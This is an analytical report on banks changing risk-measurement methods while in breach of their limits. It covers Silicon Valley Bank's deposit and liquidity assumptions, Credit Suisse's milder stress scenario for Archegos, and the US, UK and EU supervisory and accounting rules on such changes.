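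The bank did not back-test its interest rate risk models, so it did not regularly check its assumptions against what depositors later did. It had also done little testing of how much the results depended on those assumptions.

The text of the review gives no EVE figure from just before or just after the change, so the size of the effect is unclear. The bank could easily have measured it by rerunning the same risk model with the previous duration.

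### Hedges removed

While the bank was changing the deposit assumption, it was also removing hedges, contracts that would have protected its interest income if rates rose. It started in March 2022 and removed the last of them in July. Managers expected a recession to bring rates down and wanted to protect income if that happened. They could also take a profit on the hedges.

Removing the hedges lengthened the duration of the securities portfolio, which made EVE more sensitive to a rise in rates. According to the review, the bank expected the longer deposit duration to offset this. The new assumption therefore improved the figure for risks the bank already had and also allowed it to take on new ones.

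The small bank in the example can do the same. Suppose it drops a hedge and the duration of its assets rises from five years to five and a half. With an assumed deposit duration of four years, the reported loss of EVE is 19%, just inside the 20% limit, but under the original assumption of two years it would be 37%. The bank now carries more risk than it did during the breach, but it appears to comply.

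Interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers moved money into accounts that paid interest. The actual duration of the deposits fell while that of the securities grew, and EVE soon breached its limits again. Unrealised losses on the held-to-maturity securities rose from about $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later. The bank reported equity of $15.5 billion, so recognising those losses would have left about $0.3 billion.

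### The liquidity stress tests

The bank changed assumptions again in the autumn, this time in its liquidity stress tests. These estimate how much cash a bank would need if customers withdrew money under stress, and compare that with the cash it could raise. In November 2021 supervisors had criticised the existing test as too mild, so the bank built a new one. Its first results, in the summer of 2022, revealed weaknesses.

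From July 2022, federal rules required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress, as measured by its own test. It repeatedly fell short. The 30-day shortfall was about $18 billion at the end of August, and the 90-day shortfall was about $23 billion at the end of September. Managers and supervisors called the 30-day gap "operational", meaning the bank owned the assets but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash quickly enough. The review treats the gap as an apparent breach of the rules.

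In October the bank changed how it estimated the cash it would need for loans it had promised but not yet paid out, and for payments it had to make within the day. The first change reduced the 30-day requirement in the combined scenario by about $8 billion, and the second by about $5 billion. Together, these reductions equal more than two-thirds of the August shortfall, although the shortfall had changed by October. The bank also took measures beyond changing its estimates, such as borrowing more from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to banks.

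The review is more cautious about motive here than for EVE. It could not establish from the bank's papers or interviews with supervisors why managers made the October changes, but it notes that they did so during severe shortfalls and that the new assumptions were much less conservative. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* nevertheless concludes that the bank changed how it measured both risks instead of fully addressing them.

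Another assumption in the test may have mattered more. The bank assumed that a material part of the withdrawals in a crisis would happen only after the first 30 days. Supervisors who reviewed the test in early 2023 thought the bank had not sufficiently supported this assumption. In the worst case, counting those withdrawals in the first 30 days would have added $27 billion to that period's outflows, about twice the reduction from the October changes. Supervisors had not finished their review when the bank failed.

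### What the board, its committees and supervisors knew

The risk appetite statement set by the full board did not include EVE. It covered interest rate risk only through net interest income, the difference between the interest a bank earns and the interest it pays, and only for a gradual fall in rates of one point over a year. The board's main measure therefore left out a rise in rates, which was the danger EVE had indicated.

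The review found no evidence that the full board knew EVE had been breaching its limits for years. It also found that managers did not give the full board adequate information about risks. Neither finding shows that managers concealed the April change, and the review does not report whether they mentioned it to the full board.

Some directors knew more than others. The board's Risk Committee received reports of the EVE breaches and met 18 times in the year before the failure, more than twice as many times as before, according to Banking Dive. Judge Freeman found in 2026 that the finance and compensation committees also knew of the continuous breaches. If the FDIC's account of the January 2022 report is correct, the Risk Committee also knew that the bank planned to deal with the problem by changing its deposit assumptions, so the method change would not have been undisclosed to that committee.

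| | EVE breaches | April 2022 deposit assumption | October 2022 liquidity assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | No evidence that it knew | Review does not say | Review does not say |
| Risk Committee | Received reports | Saw the plan in January 2022, the FDIC alleges | Review does not say |
| Asset-liability committee (officers only) | Knew | Discussed the idea in 2021, the FDIC alleges | Review does not say |
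| Supervisors | Saw them in examinations from 2020 | Heard the proposal in January 2022 | Knew, and planned to assess them in 2023 |

Even the officers on the asset-liability committee only occasionally received analysis of how key assumptions affected the results. They could therefore discuss a new assumption about deposit duration without regularly seeing how much it affected the reported risk.

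Managers did not give the full board a substantial account of the deposit outflows and the resulting liquidity dangers until November 2022, the month after they changed the stress test. The inspector general also faults the directors because their committees did not sufficiently challenge managers on the design and content of the risk information given to them.

The bank's chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, left in April 2022, the month the bank changed its deposit assumption, and the bank did not fill the post until December. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the risk function. A chief risk officer would normally be well placed to explain a method change to directors, though the bank had begun planning this one before Izurieta left.

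The bank had voluntarily published EVE results for a decade but left them out of its last annual report, in February 2023, without explanation, according to Bloomberg Law. Investors reading that report could not see that the figure had moved, so they could not ask why. *Two years after SVB, EVE transparency remains sluggish*, an analysis by the trade site Risk.net, found that fewer than half of the largest US banks published EVE figures.

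### What supervisors did

Supervisors had the clearest warning of the deposit change, because the bank discussed it with them in January 2022, three months before adopting it. They recorded no concern, although the proposed duration did not match the bank's own experience. In April the bank gave them an assessment of its shortcomings in managing interest rate risk, including poor data and little formal review of results, and they again recorded no concern.

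Examiners noticed the EVE breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but never issued a formal finding about them, which would have required the bank to act. Until 2021, a unit for smaller banks supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and a single examiner had two or three weeks to cover interest rate risk and the investment portfolio, sometimes along with other subjects. The larger team that then took over considered a full examination of interest rate risk in 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 to deal with governance and liquidity first.

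In November 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco conveyed the formal finding in *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), a letter to the bank's chief executive, Greg Becker. The bank's risk models had predicted that rising rates would increase its interest income, but the income had already begun to fall. Supervisors also planned to lower the bank's rating for market risk from "satisfactory" to "less than satisfactory", but the bank failed before they did so.

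That finding rested on a visible forecasting error, which is easier to prove than an unsupported assumption. The bank could defend its assumption that deposits had a duration of several years for a long time before events clearly contradicted it. Supervisors knew about the deposit change beforehand and learned of the liquidity changes soon after they were made, but in neither case did they require the bank to justify the new assumption before relying on it.

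### The officers' defence and the 2026 ruling

Izurieta's lawyers called it "outrageous" to include her in the FDIC's suit, saying she had given sound advice and left well before the collapse, according to Claims Journal's *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025). In October 2025, a judge allowed the suit to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025).

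In a separate case that reached trial first, a trust representing creditors of the bank's former parent wanted the FDIC to return $1.71 billion the parent had kept on deposit at the bank. The FDIC replied that the parent owed more than that for mismanagement by officers it shared with the bank. The former parent's side argued that regulators were using hindsight to second-guess decisions that had been reasonable at the time (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*).

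Daniel Beck, the former chief financial officer, acknowledged on the first day of the trial that the bank had taken sustained "excessive risks" by its own definition (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*). He defended the bank's conduct the next day, testifying that it had consistently received satisfactory ratings, acted to reduce its risks and taken expert advice (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*). Supervisors did rate the bank's market risk as satisfactory throughout, which partly supports his point about ratings. The former treasurer testified that he had never seen anyone take an action he believed endangered the bank (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-SVB Treasurer Says No Risky Actions Taken Before Failure*).

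The officers also said they had doubted the accuracy of the risk model that showed the EVE breaches. Judge Freeman called this doubt "unfounded" and a pretext for ignoring the danger of rising rates, although doubt about a model's accuracy can be a good reason to change a method. She rejected the claim that the officers had relied on outside advisers, including Curinos, because they had repeatedly acted against the advisers' recommendations. She concluded that the officers had hired the advisers to lend legitimacy to their decisions.

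She ruled against the trust on 28 August 2026. She found that the officers had been negligent and disloyal to the bank, but did not find the wilful misconduct that the FDIC needed for one of its other defences. Legge's account does not list the April 2022 assumption among the breaches of duty. The ruling supports the view that officers disregarded EVE, but it does not settle whether they changed the deposit assumption in bad faith.

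### The changed assumption and the run

The losses in that ruling help separate the effect of the method change from the bank's other mistakes. The judge accepted an estimate that the bank lost at least $4.52 billion on securities it bought in 2021 while in breach. The changed assumption cannot have caused those purchases, because the bank adopted it in April 2022. She put the further loss from ending the hedges in July 2022 at about $636 million. The changed assumption could have contributed to that loss, because managers expected it to offset the effect of ending the hedges on EVE.

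The changed assumption may not have led the bank to remove its hedges. The bank started removing them before it changed the assumption, to protect its income if rates fell. It had also ignored the EVE limit for years, so it might have dropped the hedges even with the breach on record. But a director or supervisor could have used the breach as evidence against the decision. The new assumption removed that evidence just as rates were starting to rise, when reducing the risk would have cost far less than it did later.

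On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. The run began the next day. Uninsured depositors, many of them connected through the same venture capital firms, panicked and told one another to withdraw their money. On 10 March, they were waiting to withdraw another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank.

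A correct EVE figure would not have predicted the run, because EVE measures how a change in rates affects the value of assets and liabilities. The run depended on who the depositors were and how quickly they could act together. If the bank had acted on the figure in 2021 or early 2022, it might have had smaller losses to announce. The October changes to the liquidity test mattered even less to the outcome, because the shortfall of about $18 billion that the bank reported before them was less than half of what customers withdrew on the first day.

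## Credit Suisse and Archegos: a milder stress scenario for a client over its limit

In September 2020, Archegos Capital Management was far over its risk limit at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, and the bank's staff began to measure its risk against a milder market crash. They changed only the size of the market fall used in the calculation, whereas Silicon Valley Bank later changed an assumption inside its risk model. Archegos invested the private fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It defaulted in March 2021, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

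Archegos was still over its limit under the milder scenario, so the change of method explains less of the loss than it might seem to.

The main account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote it after more than 80 interviews, for a special committee of two directors from the group's board and two from the boards of subsidiaries. The UK bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined two Credit Suisse subsidiaries £87 million, and its *Final Notice* (2023) of the fine adds detail on the scenarios and on who approved what.

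### Margin and scenario limits

A prime broker lends hedge funds and similar clients money to buy shares, or lends them shares to sell. The client pays part of the price itself, called the margin. With $5,000 and a margin of 20%, a client can hold $25,000 of shares. If the client defaults, the broker sells the shares, and the margin covers the first $5,000 of any loss.

Most of Archegos's positions at Credit Suisse were swaps. In a swap, the client never owns the shares. The bank pays the client any rise in their price, and the client pays the bank any fall. The bank normally buys the same shares to protect itself, but if the client stops paying, the bank still owns shares that have lost value and has only the client's margin to cover the loss.

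A scenario limit is a ceiling on what the bank could lose if a client defaulted in an assumed market fall. Analysts take the client's long positions, which gain when prices rise, and subtract its short positions, which gain when prices fall. In simplified form:

exposure = assumed fall × net long positions − margin

Credit Suisse's standard test for these clients, the Severe Equity Crash, assumed that shares fell 30% in a month in developed markets and 45% in emerging markets and Japan. The Bad Week Equity Crash assumed falls of 20% and 30% in a week. These falls are two-thirds as large, so the loss before margin is a third smaller. The exposure shrinks by more than a third because the margin stays the same.

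A hypothetical client has net long positions of $4.2 billion in developed markets, has posted $350 million of margin and has a limit of $250 million.

| $ million | Severe Equity Crash | Bad Week |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before margin | 1,260 | 840 |
| Exposure after margin | 910 | 490 |
| Largest net long position within the limit | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The exposure falls by 46%, and the client can now hold positions 50% larger under the same limit. To keep the old $2 billion ceiling on positions, the bank would have to cut the limit from $250 million to $50 million.

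### How Archegos came to be over its limit

In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut the margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. It reasoned that the swaps were mostly short and offset the long positions Archegos held elsewhere in the bank. During 2020 the swaps became mostly long, but the bank kept the low rate. It also fixed the margin in dollars at the start of each swap, so the percentage shrank as the shares rose. By 1 September 2020 the average was 5.9%.

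The bank's second measure of the danger, potential exposure, estimated the most it could lose from a client's default at a 95% confidence level. The bank changed how it calculated this measure in January 2020. Many clients' figures rose, staff traced some of the large increases to faulty data or calculations, and risk managers began to discount the measure altogether. Archegos's figure reached $528 million in August against a limit of $20 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority considers the doubts unwarranted because the bank confirmed the new method's accuracy in February 2021. Everyone concerned knew the method had changed, but they were still misled because they blamed the new method for a rise that came largely from the client.

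### The switch to Bad Week

Under the severe scenario, Archegos's exposure was $604 million in mid-July 2020 and $921 million at the end of August, against a limit of $250 million. The bank's independent credit risk managers insisted in late August that Archegos add no more long positions at the existing margins. The prime brokerage business, which earned the revenue from Archegos, urged them to judge the client by the Bad Week scenario instead. According to the UK supervisor, the proposal came from the business's own risk unit, Prime Services Risk. A former salesman who had handled the Archegos account had run the unit since February.

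The credit risk managers agreed. According to Credit Suisse's report, Archegos was monitored under the milder scenario from September 2020 to February 2021, though the UK supervisor puts the start in October. On 1 September, Archegos's exposure under Bad Week was just under $500 million, nearly twice the limit.

Credit Suisse made this exception for one client. It already used Bad Week as an additional measure for some others, mostly clients who traded liquid derivatives on exchanges and whose margins often adjusted automatically. The bank told the UK supervisor that using Bad Week this way was "not uncommon", but someone involved in the decision confirmed that applying it to Archegos was unusual.

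The business argued that Archegos held shares in large, heavily traded companies and that the bank could terminate the swaps on any day. A one-week crash is a reasonable test if the bank can close its positions within a week. But at the start of September, four of Archegos's positions at Credit Suisse each equalled two to four days of all trading in the share, too much to sell quickly without moving the price. In the bank's next annual review, Archegos estimated that selling its full portfolio would take two weeks to a month, although it could sell more than half within days. The right to terminate also gave the bank little protection while staff feared that using it would lose them the client. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the subsidiary holding the swaps had approved the change without due skill, care and diligence.

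Nobody lowered the $250 million limit, which was set for severe scenarios, to match the milder one. In early 2021 the credit risk managers doubled it to $500 million. The milder scenario or the higher limit alone would leave the hypothetical client in breach. Together they would bring its exposure, $490 million under the milder scenario, within the limit without the client selling any positions or posting more margin.

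Credit Suisse kept the old measure. Prime Services Risk tracked Bad Week in its weekly reports, while the credit risk managers kept running the severe scenario and reporting the results to risk committees in the UK. The bank had something close to a parallel run, which JPMorgan had lacked in 2012.

### A higher limit and a different subsidiary

The swaps belonged to a UK subsidiary that had its own $400 million limit on losses in a broader crisis, in which several markets moved at once. Archegos's exposure in this scenario was $799 million on 25 September. If the exposure stayed over the limit past 6 October, staff would have to report the breach to the subsidiary's risk management committee.

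On 2 October senior risk managers in the UK received a proposal to raise the limit temporarily to $900 million, and they approved it that evening. The new limit was only $100 million below the subsidiary's limit for clearing houses and major governments. UK credit staff had noted that Archegos was already over $900 million and that selling its positions would take several days, but the supervisor found no evidence that these objections reached the people who approved the increase. After the increase, the breach no longer needed reporting. Staff still told the committee about the higher limit, but its members did not discuss it.

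In December the bank moved Archegos to another UK subsidiary with a standard limit of $800 million, as part of a plan to close the first one. Archegos immediately exceeded the new limit. It remained over its own $250 million limit, even under the Bad Week scenario.

### How far the warnings travelled

From November 2019 until the default, the two heads of prime brokerage and the head of equities received weekly reports that covered Archegos. Neither head of prime brokerage believed he was responsible for American clients' swaps or claimed to know much about Archegos.

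The most important meeting was the first meeting of a new committee on risky clients, on 29 September 2020. The chief risk officer and the chief operating officer of the investment bank chaired it together. The committee's papers gave Archegos's exposure under the severe scenario as $921 million. The minutes record four steps that the business and the credit risk managers had agreed. These include higher margins on new trades and the move between subsidiaries, but not the change of scenario. The committee set no deadline for ending the breaches and did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021.

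Paul, Weiss found no evidence that any executive on this committee passed the warnings to more senior managers or to the board. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer learned of the trouble on the evening of 24 March, two days before the default, and neither recalled hearing of Archegos before then. The directors probably learned of it no earlier, and they could not have judged the choice of scenario for a client they did not know about.

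The directors did have reason to ask about limits in general. In March 2020, the collapse of another client, the hedge fund Malachite, had cost the bank $214 million, and the board had demanded an investigation and further internal audits. One of those audits, in October 2020, found just over 1,000 open breaches of credit limits across the investment bank's trading clients. The 824 breaches caused by market movements were on average 100 days old. A director who read that audit could have asked which clients had the largest breaches.

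US rules also require the board or chief executive of a unit that deals in swaps to review quarterly reports on its risks, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net. Credit Suisse's chief financial officer was also chief executive of both UK subsidiaries and sat on their boards, but it is not known who at the bank was responsible for those reports.

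### Scenario, margin and delay

In February 2021 the credit risk managers wanted to return to the severe scenario and collect another $1 billion of margin from Archegos. Prime Services Risk doubted that the severe scenario was sensible and replied that asking for $1 billion was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos eventually posted $500 million, largely by converting surplus margin it already held at the bank.

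The milder scenario helped the business in this dispute. It put the exposure at less than twice the limit instead of more than three and a half times, and staff also used it to measure progress. When they proposed the $900 million limit in October, they gave assurances that they were working to reduce the Bad Week exposure, but a month later it had not fallen. But the severe figure was available throughout, and the managers who saw it did not act on it urgently. Keeping the old scenario would probably have changed little unless somebody had also enforced the limit.

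Thin margin did far more damage than the milder stress scenario. Risk.net's *Credit Suisse held just 10% margin against Archegos book* reported that the bank let Archegos hold positions worth ten times its margin, compared with four or five times at Goldman Sachs. In February 2021 the bank's software engineers calculated that the rules it already applied to Archegos's ordinary shareholdings would require another $3 billion on the swaps. The head of Prime Services Risk asked for less strict rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the resulting proposal.

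At its March meeting, the committee on risky clients gave the business a couple of weeks to move Archegos to margins that adjusted with its portfolio. If that made no progress, the business was to ask Archegos for $250 million. Meanwhile, between 11 and 19 March, the bank returned $2.4 billion of surplus margin to Archegos. The contract obliged the bank to return the surplus on request, but also allowed it to raise the required margin on three days' notice, which might have let it keep some of the money. Any extra margin held when Archegos defaulted would have reduced the bank's loss.

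The severe scenario was also a poor guide to the size of the loss. The highest exposure reported to the committee in March was $1.4 billion, about a quarter of what the bank eventually lost. The scenario assumed that all shares in a region fell together, so a bet against the whole market appeared to offset a large holding in one company. Archegos added almost $1 billion of such bets late in 2020, at the bank's urging. They would have cut the exposure by nearly $300 million in a 30% crash, but they gave little protection against a collapse in a few shares, which is what happened. Tencent Music fell 20% on 24 March, while ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest position, was falling for a third day. The calculation also counted surplus margin that Archegos was free to withdraw.

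Archegos had built up similar positions at other banks. On 25 March it told its brokers that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. The brokers lost about $10 billion between them, more than half of it at Credit Suisse.

Paul, Weiss found no fraud or ill intent among the bank's staff. The bank punished 23 people and removed nine executives, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. Credit Suisse wrote in its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021) that its board and executives fully shared the law firm's concerns. The special committee recommended that the bank "treat limits as limits", re-examine its measures of exposure and make sure employees understood them. By then the bank had imposed strict time limits for ending breaches, which the committee on risky clients had failed to do in September.

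## Bank, accounting and company law on changing a method

Nobody has shown that the full board of JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank or Credit Suisse knew at the time that staff had changed the method behind a breached limit. Rules about changing methods already existed. US bank supervisors had published detailed guidance on risk models nine months before JPMorgan replaced its own model.

Three bodies of rules cover changes to a method. Bank supervisors decide which changes they want to hear about, and when. Accounting rules require companies to show investors how a change affects their results. Company law sets out what directors must do to stay informed.

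### US bank guidance in 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, in 2011. It was the standard American text for fifteen years. It covered any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. Its list of uses included "measuring compliance with internal limits", so it applied to the figures that directors watch as well as those that determine a bank's capital.

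Under SR 11-7, a bank should validate any material change in a risk model's structure or technique before using it. Staff who adjust an existing model should also test both versions' forecasts against later outcomes, which the guidance calls parallel outcomes analysis. Comparing the forecasts with actual losses can show which version is better, whereas a parallel run alone shows only how far they disagree. If the adjusted version doesn't outperform the original, it probably needs more work before replacing the original.

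The guidance said banks should let only approved people change computer code and should record every change. It warned that spreadsheets were especially prone to problems. Control staff could let a business use a risk model temporarily before validation was complete, but with safeguards such as a deadline for finishing validation and limits on use until then.

SR 11-7 also told banks to examine the motives behind comments from a risk model's users and to seek criticism from people outside the business, because users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office behaved this way in 2012, when it attacked the capital measure that had risen and welcomed the new value-at-risk figure that had halved.

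SR 11-7 gave the board a more general role. Directors or their delegates were to approve the bank's policies on risk models and review them every year. Senior managers were to report regularly to the board on significant model risk, the danger of relying on risk models that are wrong or misused. Internal auditors were also to report their findings on risk models to the board. But SR 11-7 did not require managers to tell directors about a particular change, or to give them the figure the old method would have produced.

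In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a much shorter text. The OCC (2026) withdrew its own handbook on model risk management at the same time. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares the old and new guidance. The agencies dropped the passages on parallel outcomes analysis and on checking computer code, the detailed duties of directors, and the annual review of policies. The new text does not mention boards of directors.

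The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model, which now has to be complex and cannot be simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's value-at-risk calculation would still qualify because it applied statistical theory, even though it ran in Excel. Credit Suisse's switch for Archegos is a harder case. It replaced an assumed market fall of 30% with one of 20%, which changes a number in a multiplication, and a bank could argue that no model had changed. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and fast-changing. The agencies have promised to ask for public comment on how banks use these technologies.

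There are good arguments for the shorter text. Another law firm, Davis Polk, writes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, and that many people thought it too prescriptive. If every correction needs months of paperwork, a bank keeps using figures it knows are wrong. The old text's detail also did not protect JPMorgan or Silicon Valley Bank, which both changed their methods while it was in force. But a supervisor objecting to a missing parallel test could cite a passage in SR 11-7. Under the new guidance, failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

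### Notice of changes that affect capital

US supervisors have been more specific about changes that affect capital. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Relating to Notifications of Material Changes to Advanced Systems* (2014) covers banks that use their own risk models to calculate risk-weighted assets. If a planned change could have a material effect, these banks should tell supervisors at least 30 days before the start of the quarter in which it takes effect.

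Supervisors aim to give preliminary feedback within 90 to 120 days. A bank that gives notice on 1 June can therefore expect this feedback between the end of August and the end of September, after it has used the new method for two or three months. The Federal Reserve encourages banks to start discussions well before the deadline, and supervisors may recommend that a bank postpone a change.

The bulletin's strongest provisions deal with small changes that add up. A bank should estimate the effects of its planned changes, individually and combined, and give supervisors a history of how changes in recent years have affected risk-weighted assets. It should also keep an inventory of past and planned changes, with their cumulative effect over several years. A supervisor can use this record to see when several modest reductions in risk-weighted assets have produced a large one. Directors could use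 it too, but the bulletin provides for internal reporting only to senior management.

The Federal Reserve did not list this bulletin among the documents that the 2026 guidance replaced. But the bulletin relies on SR 11-7 for its definition of a model, so the repeal of SR 11-7 leaves some doubt about how broadly banks should now read the bulletin.

### The Bank of England's SS1/23

The British approach puts more weight on who is responsible. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, set out its expectations in a supervisory statement, *SS1/23* (2023). Its *PS6/23* (2023), which published the final policy, limits the statement to firms with permission to use internal risk models to calculate capital. The text of the statement, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect in May 2024.

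Prentice writes in *The UK's Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* that the statement's five principles also apply to practices at board level. They cover identifying and classifying risk models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the harm from weak models. The board approves the framework and decides how much model risk the firm will accept. The firm also makes a named senior manager responsible for the framework, which gives the supervisor someone to question if a change goes wrong.

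SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the American guidance of 2026. Under SS1/23, firms should also consider similar controls for complex rules and calculations that are not models but materially affect decisions. A stress calculation for a single client might be one of these. Like SR 11-7, SS1/23 provides for regular reports to directors on model risk in general. It does not require managers to show the board the old and new figures side by side each time they change a method.

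### The European Union's thresholds

EU law replaces much of this judgement with numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) applies to banks that use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate credit risk. It sorts changes in a rating system, the set of methods a bank uses to rate one kind of loan, by how much they lower risk-weighted assets:

- A change needs the supervisor's approval if it lowers the figure for the rating system by 15% or more, or the bank's total for credit risk by 1.5%.
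- A smaller change needs at least two months' notice if it lowers the figure for the rating system by 5% or more.
- Any other change needs notice only after the bank has made it, at least once a year.

The regulation also lists kinds of change that fall into one of the two higher categories whatever their size. When in doubt, the bank must choose the higher category.

To measure the effect, the bank applies both methods to the same loans at the same date. In the notation used earlier, with M0 and M1 for the old and new methods and x1 for the present state of affairs, the two tests are:

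fall for the rating system = [M0(x1) − M1(x1)] ÷ M0(x1)

fall for the bank = [M0(x1) − M1(x1)] ÷ total for credit risk before the change

EU law requires the bank to calculate the effect of the method separately, or to estimate it from a representative sample if a precise figure is not feasible.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, of which €12 billion come from its mortgage rating system. Analysts propose a new way to estimate losses on mortgages. If the change is not on one of the lists, its treatment under the regulation depends on its effect, as the table shows.

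| Mortgage figure under the new method | Fall for the rating system | Fall for the bank | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10.0 billion | 16.7% | 2.0% | Get approval |
| €10.4 billion | 13.3% | 1.6% | Get approval |
| €11.3 billion | 5.8% | 0.7% | Give two months' notice |
| €11.6 billion | 3.3% | 0.4% | Report it afterwards |
| €13.0 billion | None (a rise) | None (a rise) | Report it afterwards |

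To apply for approval, the bank submits a description of the change and its purpose, technical documents, the independent validation report, the effect on risk-weighted assets and the version numbers of the old and new risk models. It must also confirm that its "competent bodies" have approved the change. For a notice, the bank still describes the change and gives its effect, but it need not send the validation report or the technical documents.

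A bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones, but that rule does not clearly cover changes with separate origins. Four unrelated corrections over two years, each lowering the mortgage figure by 4.5%, would bring it from €12 billion to just under €10 billion. A single change of that size would need approval, but the bank could report each of the four after the fact. The American bulletin is better on this point because it calls for the cumulative effect.

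The thresholds for credit risk also do not apply to increases. A supervisor has less reason to worry about a method that makes a bank hold more capital, but a board can still mistake the increase for a rise in risk. The thresholds miss offsetting changes too. If a new method lowers the figure for risky mortgages by 20% and raises it by the same amount for safe ones, the total may not change, but the bank's loan officers will have a reason to make riskier loans.

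The European Commission's *Article 1 Amendments to Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014*, part of Regulation 2015/942, extends the system to internal risk models for trading portfolios, including value-at-risk. For these models, increases count as well as decreases. A bank needs approval for a change that moves the risk figure by 10%, or the total capital requirement from its market-risk models by 5%, provided the effect is at least 1% on the first day of testing. It has to run the old and new methods in parallel and compare them daily for up to 15 business days, stopping early if the effect reaches a threshold. Less important changes require two weeks' prior notice instead of two months'. A new risk model that halved value-at-risk, as JPMorgan's did, would far exceed the 10% threshold.

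In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these technical rules, proposed to require fewer approvals for credit-risk changes. EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would still require approval for all fundamental changes, such as a complete redesign of a rating system. Many other changes on the present list, including changes to how the bank validates its risk models and the removal of years of data from the estimates, would need approval only if they crossed a numerical threshold. Otherwise, the bank would have to give two months' notice. The draft still needed the European Commission's endorsement at the time.

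The EBA's main reason is that supervisors have too many applications to examine. Banks wait a long time for permission to make improvements, and supervisors have less time to investigate weaknesses they have noticed themselves. These are real problems. The drawback of relying more on thresholds is that a change that has little effect on today's loans can have a large one in a recession. Removing the years of a past crisis from a bank's data will usually lower its estimates, but the size of the effect depends on the loans it holds on the day of the test.

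The EBA does not expect banks to report changes that follow directly from a new capital law and do not affect how well a rating system performs. One example is the removal of a multiplier of 1.06 from the formula for risk weights. With everything else equal, this lowers risk weights by 5.7%, a change that would have required two months' notice if the bank had chosen it. Supervisors don't need notice because they know the law, but a director who sees only the lower figure may think that risk has fallen.

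EU Regulation 575/2013, the capital law that these rules supplement, requires senior managers to notify the board or one of its committees of material changes to established policies that will materially affect how rating systems operate. This duty goes further than SR 11-7 did, but the regulation does not specify that the notice must include the old figure or explain how the change affects a limit.

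These thresholds also apply only to figures that determine capital. Silicon Valley Bank's estimate of how rising rates would affect its economic value was an internal measure, and so was the exposure that Credit Suisse compared with its limit for Archegos. Under EU-style rules, the size of the changes to these measures would not have made a supervisor's approval necessary.

### Accounting: restating the past

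US accounting rules, by contrast, usually let a company change a method without permission, but protect investors by making it recalculate its past results. Topic 250 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 250) applies when a company chooses to move from one acceptable accounting principle to another, for example in how it values its inventory. The company must justify the new principle as preferable and restate the earlier years in its accounts as though it had always used that principle, unless restating them is impracticable.

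The company must also explain why the new principle is preferable and disclose how the change affects profit and other items in the current year and the restated years.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Old principle | 100 | 90 |
| New principle | 110 | 115 |

Without restatement, investors would compare 100 with 115 and see profit rise by 15%. Restatement replaces the 100 with 110, which reduces the rise to about 5%. The company must also disclose that the new principle added 25 to this year's profit, so a reader can work out that profit would have fallen to 90 under the old one. ASC 250 therefore gives investors both years' profit under both principles. The SEC's rule on market-risk disclosures lets a company leave out part of this comparison.

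SEC rules also require a listed company that voluntarily changes an accounting principle to file a letter from its auditor on whether the new principle is preferable in the company's circumstances. The letter accompanies the first quarterly or annual report after the change, so the company is usually already using the new principle when investors see the letter. If no authority has established which of two principles is better, the auditor may rely on the company's business judgement if it seems reasonable. The letter is a useful check on changes made without good reason, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison with real outcomes.

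The auditor then applies AS 2820, the consistency standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of US listed companies. The auditor checks whether the new principle is acceptable, whether the company has accounted for the change correctly and disclosed it adequately, and whether it has justified why the new principle is preferable. If a material change passes these tests, the auditor adds a paragraph about it to the audit report. If it fails, the auditor treats the accounts as departing from accounting rules, which can lead to a qualified or adverse opinion.

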